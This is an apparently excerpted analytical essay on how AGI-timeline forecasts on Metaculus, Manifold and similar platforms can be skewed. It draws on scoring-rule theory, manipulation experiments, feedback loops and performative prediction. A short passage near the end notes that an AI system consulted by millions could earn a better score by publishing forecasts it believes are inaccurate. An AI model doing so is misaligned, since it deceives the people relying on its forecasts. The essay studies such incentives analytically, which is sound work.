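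Forecasters also have reasons other than points and money to be accurate. Many put in long, unpaid hours because they care about their record, and Sempere and Lawsen describe communities on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open (a public forecasting site) that frown on people who pursue a good score at others' expense. Both add to w, but nobody knows how much they add on a question that may not resolve for years.

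### One forecaster among 1,900

One objection is that k is also tiny. Metaculus's general AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters. If all had equal weight, one person raising their probability by ten percentage points would raise the average by about 0.005 percentage points. Suppose moving the published probability from 0 to 1 is worth 0.05 to this person. Their k is then 0.05/1,900, or about 0.000026, and with w = 0.25 they would exaggerate by about 0.005 percentage points. A ten-point exaggeration would be their best choice only if w were about 0.00013.

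I expect an ordinary user acting alone to report honestly, because the gain from lying is too small to be worth the effort.

 

The reply is weaker for a few people who act alone. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a new one gets more than 1/1,900 of the total weight. Someone who believes that a bigger budget this year could prevent human extinction may also think that even a tiny influence on it is worth having.

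It also fails for organised groups. If 100 forecasters agree to act in their common interest, each counts the benefit to all 100, which makes k 100 times larger. Each then exaggerates 100 times as much, and together they move the average 10,000 times as far as one person acting alone would. With the invented numbers above, that is still only about 0.03 percentage points. But if the 100 don't care about their scores and report 100% where they believe 30%, the average rises by 3.7 percentage points.

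One person has more influence in a small panel. In a panel of 30, each answer contributes a thirtieth of the average. Many panels publish the median instead, which is harder to shift. Somebody who already expects AGI earlier than the median can't pull it earlier by naming an even earlier date. Only somebody who expects AGI later than the median can do that, by giving a date before it, and one person can move the median no further than the next answer. Metaculus pools whole probability curves before taking a median, so almost anyone can have some effect by moving probability from after the median date to before it.

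A named expert whose personal timeline a funder reads directly has the most influence, because their forecast isn't averaged with anyone else's. They also have a reputation to protect, which raises w, but if they forecast a date decades away, they may retire before anyone can tell whether they were right.

In a prediction market, influence depends on money, not the number of accounts. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), a market with more traders is harder to move.

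### Paying forecasters who have a stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, looks for a payment that would make such a forecaster honest. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a rented banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough, and in the park otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Under an ordinary proper score, the forecaster will exaggerate the chance of rain whenever their true estimate is just below the mayor's threshold.

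Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever they gain from the decision. If the kickback is worth $50, the mayor pays $50 less after renting the hall. The forecaster's total income then equals the proper score, so honest reporting again maximizes their expected income. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

The forecaster might refuse to take part, especially if the mayor seems likely to rent the hall anyway. To prevent this, the mayor has to offer a score at least as valuable as what the forecaster could expect from their favourite decision. The more the mayor's and forecaster's interests conflict, the more this costs. The subsidy also grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

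The mayor must also know the size of the kickback. If the mayor knows each of the forecaster's possible gains only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain up to 2δ by misreporting. The misreport can be no larger than √(4δ/m), where m measures how sharply the score penalizes errors. A steeper score lowers this limit, as it lowers the misreport in the formula p + k/(2w), but because the decision changes at a threshold, doubling the steepness lowers the limit by only about 30%. The steepness matters only near the threshold, so the mayor can save money by using a flatter score elsewhere. Keeping the threshold secret reduces the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it, since the forecaster can still guess where the threshold is.

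Markets have a similar problem with unknown stakes. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues model a market on next season's flu with two traders, the first of whom may be a vaccine company that profits from a high final price. If everyone knows about the company's stake, the market can often still reveal all the traders' information. A company with evidence of a bad season bids so high that a company without it would lose money by doing the same, so the second trader believes the bid. If the second trader isn't sure whether the first has a stake, and the stake is large enough, some information is always lost. AGI forecasts look more like this second case, because many forecasters are anonymous and few disclose who funds them.

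### Decision markets

A funder might instead ask what each possible grant would achieve. The economist Robin Hanson proposed making such choices with decision markets, in which the decision maker opens one prediction market for each action, takes the action with the best forecast, and cancels the bets on the others. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that these markets can reward lying even when the forecaster has no stake in the decision.

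*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar bets, so the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse option, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Othman and Sandholm found that no scoring rule can prevent this kind of lie in a market if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

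The company can fix this by leaving the choice partly to chance. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the company must give every action some probability of being taken, and divide the payment by the probability of the action it takes. If the company takes the less promising action 1% of the time, it multiplies the payments for that action by 100. On average, experts then earn what they would have earned if the company could observe the results of both actions. In the energy example, an honest expert now expects to earn 2/9 of a point, and one who lies about wind expects to lose about 0.1 of a point.

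The drawback is that the company must sometimes choose the option it expects to be worse. It can do this rarely, but then the payments on those occasions become enormous. A charitable funder might also struggle to explain to its donors why it deliberately funded the weaker proposal. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) still describes using market-like mechanisms for real decisions as a hard problem.

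### Scoring against a proxy

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the random choice by scoring forecasts against something other than the final outcome. For example, a company choosing between two products has private evidence about which will sell. It asks experts to predict that evidence, pays them according to their accuracy, and then picks the product that looks better. The payments don't depend on which product it picks, so it doesn't need to choose at random.

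A company without evidence of its own can give one adviser a share of the profits in exchange for the adviser's evidence. It can also ask two people and reward them for agreeing with each other, with a correction for blind agreement. With two people, nobody has to wait for the product to succeed or fail. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the version with private evidence, with each piece of evidence pointing the right way two-thirds of the time. The simulated experts and company learned to choose about as well as an ideal statistician who had all the evidence.

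### What would work for a date

A funder who wants to know when AGI will arrive has little use for decision markets. AGI either arrives by 2035 or doesn't, and everyone will see which, whatever grants the funder makes. There are no cancelled bets, so there is no need to choose at random. (This ignores any effect that the grants themselves have on the date.)

Boutilier's rule fits better, because in his model too the decision doesn't affect the outcome. A funder could apply it to a small panel whose grants it knows about, but not to an anonymous crowd. Even with a panel, the funder would have trouble putting a monetary value on someone's wish to prevent a catastrophe. Taking back the value of a grant would also defeat the grant's purpose. Boutilier's more practical advice is to ask experts who have little at stake or who want the same things as the decision-maker.

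A proxy would help most with the delay. The funder could recruit a separate panel, keep its answers secret, and pay other forecasters for predicting the panel's median. These forecasters would be paid within weeks, before any upheaval. If that raised w from 0.25 to 1, the exaggeration in the earlier example would shrink from 10 percentage points to 2.5. Some would remain because these forecasters would still care about the budget, whereas Wang and Pfeiffer assume that experts care only about their pay. The two groups must also not collude, which is hard to guarantee in a field where many people know each other. If the secret panel is biased, the funder would be paying forecasters to predict a biased median.

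### Scoring that rewarded exaggeration anyway

Some platforms have given forecasters a reason to misreport even if they cared only about their scores. Sempere and Lawsen found the clearest case on Good Judgment Open and other sites that used Cultivate Labs software. These sites multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score by the share of the question's life for which they had an active forecast. When a question closed early, the sites counted only the days before it closed, so a couple of weeks could count as the question's whole life.

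Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks counts in full. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. In a more extreme example, with a 1% chance that the event happens on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen put the best report at 99.86%. That looks like a mistake, since their own method gives about 88%, but both figures are far too high for someone who believes the chance is 1%.

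They point to a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts were too high in this way. They don't think the forecasters exaggerated on purpose. People can learn to exaggerate by noticing which forecasts score well.

The same rule would inflate early forecasts on any question about whether AGI will arrive by a given year. Metaculus avoids this by scoring the time after an early close as zero. This is also why its main AGI question offers so little reward.

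Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, but other participants voted against a fix. The company's private platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. As of December 2025, Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still described multiplying a relative Brier score by the participation rate. Counting the days after a question closes early would remove the flaw, but it is unclear whether the site now does this.

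Prizes for the top few places caused a different distortion, because a forecaster who needs to beat everyone else may do better by gambling. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one competitor knew the true probabilities and faced 30 others. This competitor finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting the spread of two forecasts. The advantage of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared in tournaments with about ten questions or more.

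In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, the most successful group were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worse than the luckier unskilled ones.

Metaculus's old points system was proper, but Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how the system let people earn points on many questions however wrong they were, which encouraged them to forecast everything with little thought. In November 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with a baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, and a peer score, which compares it with other people's forecasts. Copying the crowd can still earn points on both, because a combined forecast usually scores better than its contributors do on average. Sempere and Lawsen prove this for the Brier score.

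Metaculus also divides tournament prize money according to performance, so forecasters no longer have to finish in the top few to win something and have much less reason to gamble for the money. But medals still go to the top performers, and a forecaster who wants one badly enough may do better with a bold forecast than an honest one.

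## Whether the published number can be moved, and for how long

Anyone can briefly move a prediction market's price with a large enough trade. To influence funding, the new price must last until a funder looks at it, and the funder must believe it. Experiments have given mixed results on both points. In some laboratory markets manipulators achieved nothing, but in another they made the price useless. On Manifold, small random trades still affected prices two months later.

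### Laboratory markets that resisted

In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in which people traded an asset worth one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount that the asset was not worth, and the other half learned the other wrong amount, so together they knew the true value. Some traders also received a bonus that grew with the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders expected an upward push and allowed for it, so it had no effect. Traders who know that somebody is overpaying can profit by selling to that person, and their selling brings the price back down.

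*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) extends this reasoning with a mathematical model in which a manipulator wants the price to reach a certain level and the other traders are unsure what that level is. The level they expect on average has no effect on the price. More uncertainty about the level can make prices more accurate, because the manipulator's trades let informed traders profit more, so more people become informed. This only helps if people can learn enough to judge the price, and a trader who spends a month studying AGI may still not know whether a price of 40% is too high.

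*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) added observers who could watch the market but not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private signal that was right two times in three. Observers earned a fixed payment if they guessed the value correctly. The manipulators shared a target value unrelated to the true value, and their bonus depended on how many observers guessed the target. They tried to push the price towards it, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators.

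Manipulators in both experiments had fairly weak incentives. Each bore their own trading losses, but all of them shared the benefit of successful manipulation, so each would rather have let the others take the losses.

In *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Veiga and Vorsatz (2008) used a robot trader to manipulate prices. It bought early and sold late, whatever the price. According to Deck and colleagues' summary, the robot raised average prices when the asset's value was low and some human traders knew the value exactly, but even then it had no significant effect on the last price.

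### A market that manipulators ruined

Deck and colleagues designed their own experiment to favour the manipulators. Eight traders each began a three-minute round with 300 units of experimental money. A share was worth 100 if a hidden event was "Black" and 0 if it was "White". The two were equally likely, and each trader's private signal was again right two times in three.

Each signal for Black doubles the odds of Black, and each signal for White halves them. If n of the eight signals point to Black, its probability is therefore

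2^n / (2^n + 2^(8−n))

With five signals for Black and three for White, the probability of Black is 32/(32 + 8), or 80%, so a market that combined all the traders' information would have a price of 80.

Observers watched the bids and trades and divided 100 units between Black and White. Given the payoffs, the more likely an observer thought an event was, the more they should invest in it. Somebody who was 80% sure of Black did best by investing 85 units in it, which paid 71 if the event was Black and 15 if it was White. The investments therefore measured both which event the observers favoured and how confident they were.

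In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator joined the market. The manipulator knew the true event and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on the observers' mistakes, not on trading profits or losses. It was $6.25 for the round if the observers put half their money on the wrong event, and $12.50 if they put all of it there. Everyone knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

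Deck and colleagues compared this with an ordinary session and with one in which the traders simply had more money. The table shows how closely average prices and the observers' average investments followed the ideal price, using correlations where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Session | Market price | Observers' investments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| More money, no manipulators | 0.59 | 0.64 |
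| Manipulators, experienced observers | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Manipulators, novice observers | 0.02 | −0.37 |

When manipulators took part, observers could learn almost nothing from the price. The novices did worse than chance, since their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the event that occurred.

The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, although they had no reason to care about profit. The ordinary traders lost 9% on average in rounds with a manipulator, whereas in Hanson and Oprea's model informed traders gain from the manipulator's presence. However, these manipulators knew the right answer, and nobody trying to shift an AGI forecast knows when AGI will arrive.

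Some warning signs distinguished the rounds with a manipulator. They averaged about 26 trades, compared with 16 in other rounds, and their prices stayed closer to 50. The balance between outstanding offers to buy and to sell also remained informative, because the manipulators mostly influenced completed trades. The five highest-earning observers relied on this balance, while the five lowest-earning followed the price.

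A funder who sees only a published probability can't do the same. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, found that observers forecast less well from a summary of trading prices than from the full sequence of bids, offers and trades.

Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so their main result depends on eight traders and four manipulators. Twenty rounds with the same people are much weaker evidence than twenty separate groups would be. Their manipulators also differed from those in the earlier experiments in several ways: they had more money, knew the truth, lost nothing by trading badly and worked alone. The experiment shows that this combination can ruin a market, but not which part matters most.

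### Decision markets with one trader and with two

Decision markets, which a funder might use to choose between grants, can reward lying even if the trader has no stake in the decision. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people take advantage of this. The experiment used two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls. Online participants knew the numbers and traded in two markets, one for each urn, on whether a ball drawn from it would be black. A computer then drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the bets on the other. Participants could sometimes earn more by pushing down the price of the better urn, so that the computer would choose the worse one, where they had a more profitable bet.

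When participants traded alone, some of them manipulated prices. In situations where manipulation was profitable, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 39 percentage points, compared with 33 when the computer drew from both urns and there was no decision to influence. Across all situations, the worse urn finished with the higher price 22% of the time, compared with 17% when the computer drew from both.

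In a second experiment, each participant traded alongside another person, who could undo the manipulation by buying back what the first had sold. The errors were then no larger than when the computer picked an urn at random. Teschner and colleagues conclude that a second trader eliminates manipulation, but their data are too noisy to establish this. The estimated effect was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, which gives a 95% range from about −10 to +9. The 6-point effect found with lone traders is well within that range.

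They also tried making the decision partly random, which in theory should remove the reason to lie. Lone traders manipulated about as much as before, and the computer picked the worse urn 40% of the time instead of 22%. A less random rule would have picked the worse urn less often, but the result is still discouraging for a funder who hopes to fix a decision market this way. None of the participants had any outside interest in which urn the computer chose, whereas many people would care which grants a funder made.

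### Random trades on Manifold

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi report a much larger test on a working platform. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 yes/no markets on Manifold to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until each market's price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone.

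Researchers have studied several attempts to manipulate election markets, including one in which a German party asked its supporters to push up its price. Most of the effects seemed to fade quickly, but nobody knows what the prices would have been without the attempts. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment solved this problem by randomising the trades, so the "yes" and "no" groups should have had similar prices on average if the trades had no lasting effect.

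| Time after the trade | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

After 60 days, the average market still had about 2.8 of the 5 points. The estimate is rough, since the 95% range for the gap runs from about 3 to 8 points. In the 771 markets that had not yet resolved, the gap was slightly larger, at 5.9 points.

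The trades were also very cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move by 5 points. Users could buy that much for $2.

Their explanation is that traders partly learn from the price. Suppose a trader privately believes the probability is π and sees a price of p. In their model, the trader's new belief is

λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ measures how much the trader learns from the price. If π is 40%, p is 55% and λ is 0.8, the trader moves to 52% and no longer thinks the price is very wrong. In simulations with 11 traders whose beliefs were evenly spread, 40% of a 5-point push eventually disappeared if nobody learned from the price. At λ = 0.8, only 16% disappeared, and at λ = 1 none did, because everyone simply adopted the new price. More traders meant more money to correct it with. With 61 traders who learned nothing from the price,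 82% of the push disappeared.

The real markets fitted this pattern. The next table shows the share of the gap that remained after a week in different kinds of market. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance if the two kinds were really the same.

| Kind of market | With the feature | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 53% | 77% | 0.10 |
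| More trading in the past day | 49% | 81% | 0.04 |
| More traders | 67% | 83% | 0.06 |
| More comments | 69% | 84% | 0.07 |
| More trading in total | 69% | 81% | 0.19 |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The markets also differed in other ways, so these features may not have caused the faster recovery. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of the gap remained after a week.

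Racetrack bettors corrected prices much faster in an earlier experiment. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that bettors who see race after race may largely agree on what the odds should be. Cancelling the bets must also have helped the odds recover.

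#### With real money

Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them between December 2024 and February 2025. Their first results were circulating by then, and they worried that a series of 5-point moves would look suspicious, so they moved prices by 4 points instead, up or down at random, at an average cost of $15.72.

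The gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so 58% remained. Manifold then closed these markets, and only 89 had a price for the seventh day, when the gap was 3.5 points. The gap seems to have closed faster than in the play-money markets, but the real-money markets were also more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, 57% of the gap remained with real money and 49% with play money. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to think that real money protects a market of this size.

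Rasooly and Rozzi think their results somewhat understate the danger. They made one trade per market, but a manipulator could trade repeatedly, vary the amounts and post persuasive comments. However, a small shift looks plausible, while a large one might attract more attention and disappear sooner. Their main experiment used small markets, with an average of 27 traders and a minimum of 10. They did not test whether the altered prices misled anyone.

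The Manifold results are compatible with the early laboratory experiments. Traders in the 2006 experiment knew that some of the others wanted a high price, whereas traders on Manifold had no warning and could not tell a random trade from one based on new information.

### The cost of suspicion

A funder who merely suspects manipulation may ignore an honest forecast. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, measured what this can cost. Eight traders had enough information between them to work out which of three states was true, and they traded one security for each state. Four managers then looked at the trading prices and voted on a policy. The policy that suited the true state paid each manager 400 units, either of the other two cost 400, and keeping the status quo paid 100. A manager who was p sure of a state should vote for its policy only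 if

400p − 400(1 − p) > 100

which means being more than 62.5% sure.

In some markets, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the 14 sessions, everyone knew whether the manipulators were active. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance the manipulators were active.

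Prices were at least as informative when people suspected manipulation. The true state had the highest price in 95% of markets where people thought there might be manipulators but there were none, compared with 93% where everyone knew there were none. But the share of managers who voted with the highest price fell from 89% to 76%, and the share who voted for the status quo rose from 2% to 13%. If managers had always followed the highest price, they could have expected 374 units. Their actual votes were worth 237, or 63% of that.

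When manipulators were active, the true state had the highest price in 75% of markets if everyone knew about them and 68% if not. Following the price still paid more on average than the status quo, but the managers' votes earned less than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market. Between a fifth and a third of managers voted against the market rather than just playing safe, even though a clear price signal was usually reliable. In manipulated markets where the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was right 25 times out of 28.

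Choo and colleagues found no sign that managers improved with experience, although the managers learned the true state after every round. A funder using AGI forecasts gets no such feedback until AGI arrives. However, the experimental markets were built to be accurate, and forecasts of AGI dates have no comparable record, so a funder who distrusts those forecasts may be giving up much less than a manager who distrusted the markets. The experiment also suggests that someone who wants a funder to disregard an early AGI date may only need to persuade the funder that other people have moved it.

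### Moving an AGI date

None of these experiments included a question about when AGI will arrive. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that would resolve after 2025 because very long-run markets are less typical of other platforms, though they accepted that such markets might be fairly easy to manipulate. Correcting a distorted AGI price can also tie up a trader's money for years.

AGI questions also lack good outside checks. Manifold's markets seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had the same question, but for AGI, people most often cite the Metaculus date itself. If somebody shifted the Metaculus forecast, traders in Manifold's copy of the question might follow it instead of exposing the error. Comparing the forecast with LEAP's can't reveal a shift of a few months either, because LEAP defines AGI differently and its median is many years later.

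Metaculus has no trading, so shifting its date takes forecasts instead of money. Suppose 1,700 people, slightly fewer than have answered the general AGI question, have each named one date, and all dates have equal weight. Then 100 more people name dates earlier than nearly all of those. The median of the 1,800 dates is around the 900th. All 100 new dates come before it, so it is around the 800th of the original 1,700, or the old 47th percentile.

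More generally, if n existing forecasts have a weight of 1 each and m very early ones have a weight of w each, the new median is at the old percentile

½ − mw/(2n)

The formula also works for the pooled probability curve that Metaculus uses, provided the newcomers put all their probability before the new median. It doesn't matter how much earlier their dates are.

The Metaculus reading that probably dates from July 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI before March 2028 and a 50% chance before 8 November 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 1.3 months per percentile. The table applies this rate to several cases. The weights are invented because the effect depends on how old the other forecasts are.

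| Change to the 1,700 forecasts | New median, as an old percentile | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 very early forecasts join, equal weight | 47th | 4 months earlier |
| 100 forecasters with late dates switch to very early ones, equal weight | 44th | 8 months earlier |
| 100 very early forecasts join, each with 5 times the weight | 35th | 19 months earlier |

Switching has twice the effect of joining because it also removes a late forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a group that wants a later date.

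A four-month shift would be hard to notice, because the median on this question moved by more than two years over the summer of 2026 and an outsider could not easily tell a small coordinated push from ordinary changes of mind. The shift would also matter little to most funders. In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, moving the median from 2040 to 2030 added $720 million to the first year's budget, so four months would add about $24 million if the effect is linear. That is a lot for the people receiving it, but the estimate assumes a funder who follows the date mechanically.

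A shift on Metaculus could last even without the learning that Rasooly and Rozzi describe. In a market, traders who think the price is too high can profit by pushing it down. On Metaculus, a forecaster who thinks the published median date is too early gets the best expected score by stating their real belief, which they may have done already. They have no reason to exaggerate to bring the median back.

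Because recent forecasts get more weight, though, the 100 forecasts would lose their extra weight as other people updated. The 19-month shift in the example would shrink to about four months once everyone's weight was equal again. To maintain the larger shift, the group would have to keep updating its forecasts more often than everyone else.

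## How a forecast can feed back on itself

If a group shifted the Metaculus date for AGI by a few months, the date might keep moving without further effort. If the new date changes what people do, and their actions change later forecasts, the original shift can grow or shrink. An AGI forecast could be part of at least four such feedback loops.

| Loop | How a shift comes back | What would reveal it |
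|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An earlier date attracts investment, which brings AGI sooner, or prompts caution, which delays it | Companies or governments change their plans after a forecast moves, with no other news about AI |
| Membership | An earlier date brings money into AI safety, the money brings in people with short timelines, and some of them start forecasting | The median moves although long-standing forecasters haven't changed their minds |
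| Citation | Forecasters copy a published date, and other people mistake the copies for fresh evidence | A mistake on one platform turns up on others |
| Incentive | Funders reward people who move the date, and those people use the money and influence to move it again | People who want funding give earlier dates in public than in private |

Only the incentive loop depends on people misreporting their beliefs for money; the others can occur even when everyone is honest. For example, suppose 1,000 forecasters give an average chance of 40% that AGI will arrive by 2032. Safety grants then bring in 200 more forecasters who sincerely put the chance at 70%. The average rises to 45%, and a funder who thinks this means AGI is closer might make more grants of the same kind. The newcomers may well know more about AI than the original forecasters, but the average rose because they joined, not because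 anything happened in AI.

### How much an error can grow

Suppose that a share g of any shift in the published date comes back as a further shift. An initial error of e then causes a second shift of ge, a third of g²e, and so on. If g is between −1 and 1, these add up to

e + ge + g²e + … = e / (1 − g)

An error of one year grows to 1.4 years when g = 0.3 and to 2.5 years when g = 0.6. A negative g means the response pushes the date back, so the error shrinks to 0.77 years when g = −0.3. If several loops operate at once, their values of g add.

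The full effect may take a long time to appear. Forecasters can copy a number within days, but recruiting and training new researchers takes years. With g = 0.6 and two years for each round, a one-year error would grow to 1.96 years after four years. If those four years started in December 2026, they would end in December 2030, which is later than Metaculus's current median date for general AI.

The formula applies to real news as well as mistakes. If a new AI system justifies moving the date one year earlier, copying with g = 0.6 would move it 2.5 years earlier, an overreaction of 1.5 years.

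In the outcome loop, the forecast also moves the real date. If the published date is a year too early and investors respond with g = 0.6, the forecast ends up 2.5 years earlier than it would have been, and AGI arrives 1.5 years earlier. Somebody checking the forecast's accuracy afterwards would see a one-year error, but not that the forecast had brought AGI forward by 1.5 years.

If g is 1 or more, each shift is at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. In practice the process would stop, because funders run out of money, forecasters notice that the evidence doesn't fit, and a forecast date can't be earlier than today. Even a tiny initial error could start the process, and the final date would depend mostly on what stopped it.

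### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast helps make itself true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A self-defeating forecast makes itself less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that drivers can clog the route predicted to be fastest if they all take it. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could speed up its arrival if investors react more strongly than regulators, or delay it if regulators react more strongly.

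In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be right after publication. When the forecast is plotted along the bottom of a square and the resulting outcome up the side, a continuous curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

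There can be more than one such point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers react to it, which makes the real probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published. The slope of this curve, which corresponds to g, is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so small errors near those forecasts fade if the newspaper keeps updating. At 60% the slope is about 1.2, so small errors grow. If the newspaper publishes 62%, the real probability becomes 62.4%, and repeated updates raise the forecast to 90%. If it starts at 58%, the forecast falls to 10%.

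In principle, an AGI date could work in the same way. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon might come true because everyone expects it soon and invests heavily, while a forecast that it will arrive late might come true because few people expect it soon and invest. Nobody has shown that AGI dates behave like this, but if they did, a forecaster could not use accuracy alone to choose which date to publish.

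### When the best score requires a wrong forecast

A forecaster who can influence the outcome may earn a better score by being inaccurate, even under a proper scoring rule. An example from Perdomo and colleagues uses a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version, a forecaster who predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ makes the real probability

0.5 + μ + εθ

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A forecaster who ignores their own influence says 70%, which makes the real probability 74%. If they then say 74%, it becomes 74.8%, and repeated corrections lead to 75%, where the forecast matches the real probability. In general, θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), the same form as e/(1 − g). Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated correction also converges in much more complicated prediction problems, provided the feedback is weak enough and the scoring meets certain conditions.

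However, the forecast with the best expected score has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which here means forecasting 83%. The real probability is then about 77%. The forecaster loses a little of the score because the forecast is nearly seven points too high, but gains more because a coin that lands heads 77% of the time is easier to predict than one that does so 75% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is public. For a yes/no question with a quadratic score, this error is at most the forecaster's influence (the largest slope of the response curve) multiplied by the distance between the forecast and 50%. An influence of 0.2 therefore allows an error of up to ten percentage points. Special scoring rules can make the error on yes/no questions arbitrarily small, but the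 payments for accuracy might have to range from a few cents near one probability to millions of dollars near another. No scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error for questions with three or more possible answers, such as questions about dates.

This matters little for an ordinary Metaculus user, who has only a tiny share of the crowd's influence, but more for a famous forecaster or an AI system that millions of people consult. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that a prediction market gives nearly honest forecasts if each trader has only a small share of the influence.

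### How far caution could delay AGI

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

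The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modeled how much a six-week gap in one of Anthropic's research activities delayed dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay was much shorter than the gap because Anthropic's other research continued.

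Even if Anthropic acted only because a public AGI date had moved one year earlier, a delay of two to three days would mean a g of about −0.007. Once forecasters had allowed for the delay, 362 or 363 days of the original 365-day shift would remain. There is also little sign that a public forecast caused Anthropic to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months earlier, Amodei (2026) gives the speed of AI progress since about the summer as his first reason.

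Stronger measures would have a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than stopping it altogether. One of its proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland reports that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. If governments adopted the rule because the forecast date had moved one year earlier, g would be between about −0.3 and −0.4, and the published shift would shrink to between 8 and 9 months.

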